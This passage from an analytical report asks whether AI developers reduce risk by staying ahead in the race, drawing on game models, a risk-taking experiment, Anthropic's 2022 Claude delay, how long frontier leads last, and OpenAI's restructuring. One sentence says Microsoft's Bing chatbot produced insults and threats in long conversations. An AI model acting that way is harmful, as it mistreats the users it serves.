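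The models also give little support for joining a race in order to improve it. In Gan's scenario, adding a third lab like the other two raises the risk from 53% to 75%, because each lab then faces more competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. In a large enough market, the firms in its model race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. However, the paper also finds that a cautious public developer can improve matters by entering in some circumstances. That is closer to the case for a careful company joining the race, but a public body doesn't have to satisfy investors.

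A few other models let the players differ in safety. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a frontrunner and a laggard each choose between racing and a moratorium. In its main example, a winner that races causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and a winner that observes a moratorium never does. So if one side stops alone, the risk can't rise above the 15% they would face if both raced. This is the earlier test with c equal to R, where slowing helps as long as the developer keeps some chance of leading. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sketches a race in which players spend different amounts on safety research and so face different risks, which would give some of them reason to think they should win. That analysis is preliminary, though, and the paper's main model treats the players as identical.

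Firms in these models race without any of them being reckless or unusually careful. In race games by Han and colleagues, firms that learn from one another instead of calculating an equilibrium also often ignore safety. Each of three identical labs could truthfully say that its rivals would continue if it stopped, and none of them would be a better winner than the others. A real developer that points to rivals who won't wait may well have shown that it would lose the lead by slowing down, but it still has to show that anyone is safer when it leads.

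## An experiment on falling behind and taking risks

In the equilibrium models, rivals react to a slowdown in whatever way benefits them most, but people may react differently. In an online experiment published in July 2026, researchers at Teesside University and the Université Libre de Bruxelles paid 340 people to play in pairs as rival companies racing to develop a technology. They concluded that players cut corners when they fall behind and when their rival cuts corners. Their data support the claim about copying a rival much better than the claim about falling behind.

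### The game behind the experiment

The experiment adapts a race game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Han also helped to conceive the experiment. Two firms race to complete W steps of development and win a prize, B. In each round, a firm can be safe, which costs it something and moves it forward at speed 1, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, s. A firm that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p. Firms also earn a little from their products in each round.

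The firms tend to copy more successful firms rather than work out an equilibrium. When the race is short, the prize matters far more than anything earned along the way, and two conditions determine the outcome.

Two safe firms finish together and share the prize, so each earns B/2W per round. Two unsafe firms finish sooner and each earn sB/2W per round, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both firms are therefore better off safe if

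p > 1 − 1/s

However, a safe firm that meets an unsafe one loses the prize and earns almost nothing. The unsafe firm wins all of it, worth (1 − p)sB/W per round. If a firm is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, being safe pays better only if B/2W is greater than (1 − p) × 3sB/2W, which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. In this zone, all the firms would do better if all were safe, but they learn to be unsafe because unsafe firms keep winning. With five firms in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, since a safe firm is more likely to meet at least one unsafe rival. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that the problem shrinks when some firms compete with many others and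 most compete with only a few.

### What the participants played

The experimenters recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the task. In each round, the two players in a pair chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

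The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner or tied player, unlike a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose all their points from the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds would face a 20% risk.

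The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The experimenters' formulas give these average earnings, in points, for someone who makes the same choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

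At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the best choice is to match the rival, as in Grace's "safety-or-suicide race", and two players who always choose Safe do far better than two who always choose Unsafe. But players could also vary their choices, and then nobody should choose Safe unconditionally, because a rival could choose Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win with almost no risk.

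### A higher risk hardly changed behaviour

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the experimenters had predicted more Safe choices at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They had also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict their choices in the race, but these attitudes made no significant difference.

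The experimenters added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so the small difference between the groups may come from who was in them. The difference was not statistically significant once the experimenters controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

Theory predicts a much larger change. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models play the same game, uses these predictions as a benchmark. The most common strategy should be to choose Unsafe every time at 10%, to start Unsafe and then copy the rival at 60%, and to start Safe and then copy the rival at 90%. If everyone used the strategy predicted for 90%, nobody would ever choose Unsafe.

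Most players in this experiment kept taking risks that were bad for both sides. That casts doubt on the idea that developers will slow down voluntarily once the danger is great enough, as firms do out of self-interest in Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, the players had only a few pounds at stake, so they may not have thought very hard about their choices.

### One player falls a step behind

Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and a player chooses Safe in the first two rounds while her rival chooses Unsafe. She has taken 2 steps and he has taken 3. If he keeps choosing Unsafe, she can't catch up, so she may as well choose Unsafe too and earn 2 points a round instead of 0.6. She would face no setback, because only winners face one. If he switches to Safe, she can gain half a step on him each time she chooses Unsafe.

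In the third round she chooses Unsafe and he chooses Safe, which halves the gap. Both choose Safe in the fourth. Suppose that both players somehow know that the fifth round is the last. The rules then give these expected earnings for the whole race:

| Last round | He chooses Safe | He chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses Safe | She gets 5.6, he gets 81.6 | She gets 5.2, he gets 69.6 |
| She chooses Unsafe | Each gets 43.3 | She gets 6.6, he gets 69.4 |

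She should choose Unsafe whatever he does. He would rather choose Safe if he could trust her to do the same, because he is already winning and another Unsafe move would only raise his chance of a setback. But he can see that she has good reason to try to catch him, so he should choose Unsafe too, to protect his lead.

So the incentives in the game fit the experimenters' account. Whether the players followed them is less clear. The experimenters estimated how the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) varied with each player's position and with both players' previous moves. From their estimates, one can work out the difference between a player who is one step behind and one who is level:

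| Choices in the previous round | Odds of Unsafe when one step behind, compared with level |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 34% higher |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 8% higher |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 16% lower |
| Both chose Unsafe | 19% lower |

After two Safe moves, players who were behind took more risks, as the experimenters say. If a level player would choose Unsafe half of the time, a player one step behind would do so about 57% of the time. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind took fewer risks. Even the 34% figure is statistically significant only when the analysis also accounts for each player's first move.

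In a simpler version, which uses one figure for all four situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. This may be because people who like choosing Unsafe tend to get ahead and then keep choosing it. The experimenters' chart of average choices does show more Unsafe play among players who were behind. However, they did not assign positions at random, and they looked for the effect only after their original predictions had failed. I would not put much weight on it until someone repeats the experiment with randomly assigned positions.

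The evidence on copying is better. In the simpler version, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. At those odds, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half of the time would choose it about 70% of the time. This analysis was also exploratory, and the experimenters warn that it doesn't isolate cause and effect. But they paired the players at random, so reckless people seeking each other out is unlikely to explain the pattern.

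### What this means for a leader that slows down

The copying is somewhat reassuring for a developer that fears its rivals' reaction. If people answer Safe with Safe, a visible slowdown might make rivals more careful, which would lower the risk if one of them took the lead. But copying would also make it dangerous to speed up in response to a rumour about a rival, since the rival might then do what the developer had feared.

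But slowing down also brings followers closer, and they may take more risks when the lead is within reach. Genakos and Pagliero, in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied professionals competing for large rewards and found that those just behind the leaders took greater risks. The competitors were weightlifters, who have to announce in advance how much they will try to lift, according to an earlier version of the study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*. Risk-taking increased from first place to sixth and then decreased among those ranked lower. If AI developers behave similarly, a distant rival might take more risks as a slowing leader came within reach. A leader that is far ahead could slow down somewhat without causing this.

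A careful leader may also become less careful once a rival overtakes it, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the team in front is safer only because it is ahead. The experiment gives only weak evidence that people behave this way. If they do, a developer has a reason to keep its lead, but its good behaviour so far is weaker evidence that it is safer than its rivals.

### Participants are not companies, and a catastrophe is not private

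The players were about 28 years old on average and had two minutes for each decision. They had no investors, regulators, safety staff or reputation to protect. Some of these differences might make real companies more careful, and others might make them less careful. Companies' reactions to ChatGPT in 2022 and 2023 are more direct evidence of how they behave.

There is evidence that professionals also cut corners when they race. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the structures of proteins. More promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but to a lower standard. The effect was smaller among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first. This suggests that an organisation's incentives can make it less inclined to race, though a poor protein structure does much less harm than a dangerous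 AI.

The experiment also had no group that played without a rival. Every player was in a race with the same prize and the same payoffs in each round, so we can't tell from the results how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Some people may have played Unsafe just to earn more points per round.

A more serious difference is that a setback in the game hit only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied. Players who lost therefore faced no penalty for taking risks. This alone could make people take more risks when they fall behind, but a real catastrophe would also harm whoever came second. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), for example, players who push a dangerous activity past an unknown limit threaten everyone's survival.

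A shared risk could change the players' choices in either direction. It would make recklessness dangerous for a player who was behind, but it would also make caution less rewarding for a player who was ahead, because choosing Safe would no longer be enough to keep them safe.

Han and colleagues also modeled a shared disaster, in which an unsafe firm's disaster could wipe out its safe rival's earnings. In short races, this changed neither threshold. But in those races a safe firm loses the prize to an unsafe rival anyway, so the disaster takes only the small amount it earned along the way. A catastrophe that killed people or destroyed the rest of the firm's business would be far worse for the losing firm.

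## The chatbot race of 2022 and 2023, and how long leads last now

In 2022, Anthropic had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but decided to delay releasing it. Unlike the players in the experiment, both companies had investors, staff and a market to consider, so the episode is better evidence of how developers react to one another. But it is only one case, and most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's decision comes from Anthropic.

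### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI until the end of 2020. He and several colleagues had worked there on scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve when developers use more data and computing power. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview, he says the group came to believe this trend would continue until AI mattered enormously to the economy and national security, and that anyone building such a technology had to be very careful. In his account, OpenAI's leaders accepted the first point but did not take the second seriously. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 may also have contributed. Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, quotes a May 2021 Financial Times article in which two people familiar with the group's split from OpenAI said it followed disagreements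 over the company's direction after the investment.

Anthropic's founders could have left the field altogether. In *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, Amodei gives part of the reason they stayed, which is that the technology consists of simple components and anyone with enough money can build it. The scaling laws are good evidence for this premise that someone will build powerful AI anyway. If progress depended on rare insights, a few researchers could hold it up by keeping quiet. But if progress depends on spending, as the scaling laws suggest, anything that attracts more spending will speed it up, which is less convenient for a company that wants to lead.

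When Anthropic made its case in 2023 for working near the frontier, it also wrote that it had to make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It generally did not publish research that made models more capable, because it didn't want to accelerate progress.

### Anthropic holds back Claude

Anthropic had about 50 employees when it finished the first version of Claude. The company says it trained the model in spring 2022, and Perrigo writes that it decided that summer not to release it. Amodei has said Anthropic held the model back because the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure how safe it was, and because it did not want to start a race. Anthropic used the model for safety research instead.

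OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same month as OpenAI's GPT-4. Amodei puts the delay in releasing Claude at roughly six months, so it could presumably have come out in about September 2022. The public had neither chatbot for the first half of that delay and only ChatGPT for the second.

Only the first half of the wait could have postponed a race. By the second half, the race had started, and Anthropic was mainly giving up customers, though it also gained some time for testing. Anthropic said in 2023 that it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, so a release would reveal less that was new.

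### How Google and Microsoft responded

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free research preview. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, while the company was still testing the more capable GPT-4. Even so, ChatGPT set off what Perrigo describes as a frenzy of hype and investment.

Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023 and launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public as a chatbot. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's launch.

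Both companies suffered for their haste. Google's publicity for Bard included a wrong answer about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Bing's chatbot produced insults and threats in long conversations, and within two weeks of the launch Microsoft had limited users to five questions at a time. These failures were embarrassing rather than dangerous, but they fit the worry that a company will accept more risk once a rival has moved. Google was large and profitable, and it had previously chosen to be cautious.

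### How one release can speed up everyone

ChatGPT's release suggests that a developer can affect the speed of the race as well as its own position in it. The argument for staying ahead tends to treat that speed as fixed. Amodei says that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful these models were in 2022. The frenzy began only after one company released a chatbot to the public.

A release can speed up rivals by showing that people want the product. Suppose a company thinks a chatbot would cost $3 billion to develop and has a 20% chance of earning $10 billion. The expected revenue is only $2 billion, so the company doesn't build it. If a rival's success raises the company's estimate to 80%, the expected revenue rises to $8 billion and the company goes ahead, even though its technology and safety methods are no better than before.

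Investors learn the same thing and fund chips and staff. Engineers learn that the product can be built, which helps them even if the leader publishes no details. Inside a company like Google, people who want to wait have a harder time once users can try a competitor's product.

In the test from the start of the report, this means racing can raise R, the risk if a rival leads. With the first set of numbers, total risk at full speed was 25%, and slowing reduced it as long as the developer kept more than a 25% chance of leading. Suppose the developer's releases also hurry its rivals and raise R from 30% to 34%, while slowing leaves R at 30%. Total risk at full speed is then 27%, and slowing reduces it as long as the developer keeps more than a 15% chance of leading. These figures are still invented, but they show that a developer has less reason to stay in front the more its own releases speed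 up the race.

Some people who work on AI safety would dispute that starting the race earlier was bad. Computing power gets cheaper every year, they argue, so if developers had waited, progress would have been more sudden when it came. An earlier start gives researchers more time with weak models and gives the public more warning. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to risks that Amodei had worried about for years, and Amodei testified before the US Senate in July 2023. This is a serious argument, but the boom after ChatGPT also paid for more chips and for research into better ones, which uses up some of the time that an earlier start was supposed to provide.

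### What the delay achieved and cost

On one reading, Anthropic gave up a market without slowing anyone down, since a competitor released a similar product about three months after Anthropic decided to hold back, the race began anyway, and Anthropic then joined it. On another reading, that one release sped up the whole industry, and Anthropic's restraint had delayed the acceleration. Amodei takes a modest version of the second view. NDTV quotes him in February 2026 as saying that "probably the world gained a few months".

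The readings are less opposed than they sound. A developer that holds back alone can delay the public demonstration only until the next company is able and willing to make it. Anthropic's lead was apparently a few months, so that is about the longest delay it could have achieved. The actual delay may have been shorter, because holding back a product doesn't keep it secret. In a later online discussion, one participant gave a 30% probability that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. That is a guess, but if it is right, Claude helped start the race even though it was unreleased.

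The value of a few extra months in 2022 depends on whether later models were delayed too. If they were, developers also gained a few months for safety work on much more powerful models. If the industry caught up, they gained that time only for early models, which Amodei considers too weak to have taught researchers much. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and his cautious "probably" seems about right.

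The delay also did little to encourage restraint in others. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that a pledge is credible when whoever makes it would suffer political, reputational or financial damage for breaking it. CSET calls this kind of signal a costly signal. Its full report treats the Claude delay as one, since Anthropic gave up early revenue that it could not get back. But Anthropic didn't explain the decision publicly until March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. A rival that doesn't know about a slowdown can't respond by slowing down too, which is why open slowdowns do better in the models.

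Perrigo says that waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei says the company "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". ChatGPT is still much better known than Claude. But Anthropic found other customers. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that many early customers were businesses that wanted a model that would not behave unpredictably or make up facts. In 2025, Fortune reported that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and Google in business use by some measures, and was on course for annualised revenue of almost $10 billion, more than ten times its 2024 revenue. According to CMSWire, most of its revenue came from companies that build Claude into their own products.

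So giving up first place in one market did not stop Anthropic from competing. But Anthropic also benefited from the boom that followed ChatGPT, so its case doesn't show that caution is a good strategy. By mid-2024 it had raised more than $7 billion, from Amazon and Google among others, and investors might have been less eager if OpenAI had not shown how many people would use a chatbot. A developer that held back today would be letting rivals get ahead in a market that everyone already knows is valuable.

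### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

Anthropic's first two Claude models did not overtake OpenAI's best public model, but Claude 3, released in early 2024, did by some measures. By June, TIME's *The Leadership Brief* was calling Anthropic a leading competitor to OpenAI in a race that Amodei feared could end badly.

Some people thought this broke a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled getting the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, waiting for someone else to raise the public standard before catching up. Gwern pointed out that the releases of Claude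 1 and Claude 2 fitted this pattern.

Some Anthropic employees told critics that the company had never explicitly committed to avoiding the frontier, though that might have been its general approach for a time. The company's public writing supports them on the lack of an explicit commitment. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic says that it tries to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities and describes how it had handled Claude, but doesn't promise never to lead. What Amodei told people privately is harder to establish, because the accounts come from memory and listeners can easily mistake a plan for a promise.

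But critics have a good complaint even if nobody broke a promise. Investors and recruits relied on what they thought was a policy, and Anthropic changed course without clearly saying so. The practice also ended around the time Anthropic first had a model good enough to take the lead. If a company avoids first place only while it can't reach it, its earlier restraint is weak evidence of what it will do with a lead.

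Money probably made the older approach hard to keep. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train and that frontier models in 2024 would cost about $1 billion. He thought the generation after that might cost $10 billion. A company that needs such sums has to persuade investors and customers that it can match the best product available, which is hard to do if it deliberately stays second-best.

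### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's rivals took almost a year to match GPT-4 after its release in March 2023, but they now catch up much faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a July 2026 analysis, it calculated how long each record-setting model held the top score. GPT-4 held it for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes at the top up to June 2026, and the median time at the top since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks.

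Seven weeks is shorter than the typical lead, however, because Epoch counts models and not companies. When OpenAI replaced its own record-holder with a better model, the old one lost first place but OpenAI did not. For several of the leading models, one can work out how long a rival company took to catch up from the release dates and scores that Epoch lists:

| Leading model | Released | First rival to match its score | Days until then |
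|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |

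Since GPT-4, these leads have lasted from about three weeks to three and a half months, which agrees with Amodei's estimate of a few months at most. According to Epoch AI, even the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the leading models by only about four months since January 2026.

The leading company changes less often than the leading model. In the same data, OpenAI led from September 2024 until the data end in June 2026, except for two periods of about three weeks each when Google led. Globaia, which uses a later edition of Epoch's scores, counts 12 changes of leading company since GPT-4.

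All these figures are rougher than they look. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a new lead, even when the difference is well within the margin of error, and it adjusts old scores as it adds benchmarks. The index also covers mostly released models. The first Claude would not have appeared in it for most of 2022, so a developer with an unreleased model may have a longer or shorter lead than the public record suggests.

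### Losing first place and getting it back

A developer can lose first place through a short delay. In a later analysis, from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the top score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises 1.6 points in six weeks, which is more than the 1.3 points by which GPT-5.2 Pro had beaten the previous record.

A delay as long as Claude's would hurt a developer's competitive position far more now than in 2023. If OpenAI had held back GPT-4 for six months and its rivals had not changed their plans, it would still have led by more than five months. If it had held back GPT-5.2 Pro for six months, until June 2026, Anthropic and Google would both have released higher-scoring models first.

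Companies that lost first place have also regained it, some much faster than others. OpenAI regained it from Google within about three weeks on both occasions, while Google needed seven months to do so after April 2025. Anthropic lost first place in September 2024, and ProPakistani reported its return 21 months later, in June 2026, when Epoch put Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch's July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again by 0.3 points after an adjustment to the scores, so Anthropic's return is doubtful.

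Anthropic has done better on other measures. In November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 overtook a Google model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Customers also don't always follow the rankings. In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model, but that he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5 because the new model had become less useful in many ways. Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2025, although it was behind on Epoch's index all year.

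This weakens the claim that a careful developer must never fall behind. If a lead today matters only because it affects who leads when AI becomes really dangerous, and if leads usually last a few months, then a developer that loses the lead for a while changes its odds of leading then much less than people in the race tend to assume.

The companies that regained first place were all working at full speed, so their record is weak evidence about a company that deliberately slows down, and especially about one that stops training. Anthropic delayed a release in 2022 but continued its research, so it lost customers more than capability. A developer that pauses training loses both, and investors may be less patient when it needs money to catch up.

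The other reply is that the pattern may not last. Anthropic noted in 2023 that AI was already beginning to help researchers build better AI, and that this feedback could make progress very fast. If the best model greatly speeds up work on its successor, and its developer keeps it private, a three-month lead could grow instead of disappearing. Epoch's data up to mid-2026 show no sign of leads getting longer. But a developer that expects leads to start growing soon has a stronger reason to worry about the next few months than the past two years would suggest.

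### Whether being at the front buys influence

Anthropic's defenders also value frontier status for the influence it brings, since other companies are more likely to copy the safety practices of a serious competitor. The best-documented example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that the company would need before releasing models that reached them. (Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause if those safeguards weren't ready.)

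OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies all followed within a few months of Anthropic's policy. That is roughly true of these two, though Google DeepMind took eight months. Anthropic was probably not the only cause, because the British government had also asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

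More importantly, Anthropic did not have the leading model when this happened. GPT-4 was at the top of Epoch's index in September 2023 and stayed there until the following February, so OpenAI adopted its framework while ahead of Anthropic. Google DeepMind adopted its framework after Claude 3 had taken the lead, so Anthropic's first place could have helped in that case. On the whole, the example supports staying close enough to the front for rivals to take notice, but it gives a company little reason to race for first place.

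Rivals can also copy a safety policy more easily than the restraint behind it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Perrigo that these voluntary policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" and that governments should set the rules. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, OpenAI promised to match it, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since said it will allow at least some form of them. If those evaluators get real access, OpenAI will have copied a practice that lets outsiders check what a company does, which is more useful than another policy written by the company itself.

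## OpenAI's case for changing its legal structure

OpenAI was founded on a version of the argument that a developer must stay ahead of its rivals. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes the email. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company, and answered to shareholders, so Altman proposed a nonprofit. Ten years later, OpenAI cited its competitors as a reason to restructure by loosening the nonprofit's legal control of the business.

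### The promise to stop competing

Altman, Musk and several colleagues set up OpenAI as a charity in December 2015. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, not to advance anyone's private gain. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

In 2018, OpenAI published a Charter explaining how it would pursue this purpose. It would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. OpenAI thought it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have enough influence, but it worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would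 stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of coming close.

OpenAI's promise takes effect when a rival gets ahead, which is when a competitor-contingent commitment can lapse. The promise also makes sense under the test from the start of the report. If the other project is at least as safe as OpenAI, R is no higher than c, so OpenAI would not make anyone safer by winning. The race would also have one fewer competitor, which lowers the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model.

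But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and a company that thinks all its rivals are careless will never have to stop. Not for Private Gain urged the attorneys general to ask whether OpenAI regarded other frontier companies as aligned with its mission. Any developer that uses the stay-ahead argument would find this awkward to answer, because it would need evidence to say no, and saying yes would bring the promise closer to applying. The promise is also difficult to apply when several companies are within a few months of one another, since it is hard to tell which is coming close first and each can expect to regain the lead soon.

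### The capped-profit company of 2019

Donors gave OpenAI's nonprofit $130.5 million. Musk gave $38 million of this, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). The donations were not nearly enough to pay for the computing power that OpenAI's models came to need. GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to California's attorney general.

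In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit controlled the new company through a management company it owned. Investors and employees signed a contract that put the duty to the mission and the Charter before any obligation to make a profit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

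OpenAI also capped investors' profits. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit would also control any AGI that OpenAI built, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

Altman recalled that when OpenAI was choosing this structure, someone warned that a nonprofit would get too little done and an ordinary company would do too much. In May 2023, he told the US Senate that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission.

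### Why OpenAI wanted to change it again

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors would have to balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The corporation would run the whole business. The nonprofit would own shares and do charitable work in health care, education and science, but would no longer be in charge.

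The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to reconsider. On 5 May 2025, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI wrote to Bonta to answer a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, so it was defending a milder plan than the one the petitioners had attacked.

OpenAI's argument in the letter starts with its rivals' spending. Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and Google had committed $75 billion. These companies were also offering researchers very high pay. Because OpenAI could not offer ordinary shares under its existing structure, many potential investors had declined to take part in its recent funding rounds. Those who did invest had done so on the condition that the structure change soon. OpenAI's lawyers concluded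 that if it could not keep up, AGI might end up in the hands of a few powerful people and companies with no charitable mission.

*Not for Private Gain* quotes an earlier court filing in which OpenAI said that some investors could back out of funding commitments, or demand their money back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure.

### What the critics thought the public would lose

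Ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates were among those who signed the open letter in April 2025, before OpenAI changed its plan. The signatories' main objection was that OpenAI had confused its mission with winning the race to build AGI. They argued that the charity exists to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only one way to do that. They quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

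On this view, OpenAI's structure was supposed to make it less competitive in some ways. Its founders expected investors' interests to conflict sometimes with the public's, and they chose a structure that would favour the public when that happened. If investors dislike the structure for this reason, that is some evidence that it works.

The signatories listed six safeguards that the December plan put at risk:

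1. The charitable purpose comes before profit.
2. OpenAI's leaders have a legal duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce.
3. Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest.
4. A majority of the board is independent.
5. AGI belongs to the nonprofit.
6. OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and assist it.

The plan would have ended the first two and, by default, the fifth. Press reports suggested that it would also remove the caps. OpenAI had not said what would happen to the other two.

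After OpenAI agreed to keep nonprofit control, several of the same people warned in a second Not for Private Gain letter (2025) that this control could be much weaker than before. A controlling shareholder can usually choose a company's directors but can't run the company. Even directors the nonprofit chose would have to balance the mission against profit. If they put profit first, the nonprofit could replace them, but their successors would have the same legal duties. Under Delaware law, only large shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and there was no reported case of anyone doing so.

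### What the charity had to show

A charity can change its structure, but getting a fair price for its assets isn't enough to justify the change. The critics relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. On their reading, directors exceed their powers if they clearly threaten that purpose, even if they gain nothing personally and the deal raises money for other good causes. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work.

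In response to the earlier petition, OpenAI's lawyers denied that any such sale was taking place. They said the nonprofit would keep control and exchange its existing financial interests for a large shareholding.

In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Jennings reviewed the transaction for more than a year and hired an independent financial adviser to analyse it. She sought to ensure that OpenAI put its safety mission before its financial interests, and that the nonprofit kept control and got a fair deal, both financially and in access to OpenAI's technology.

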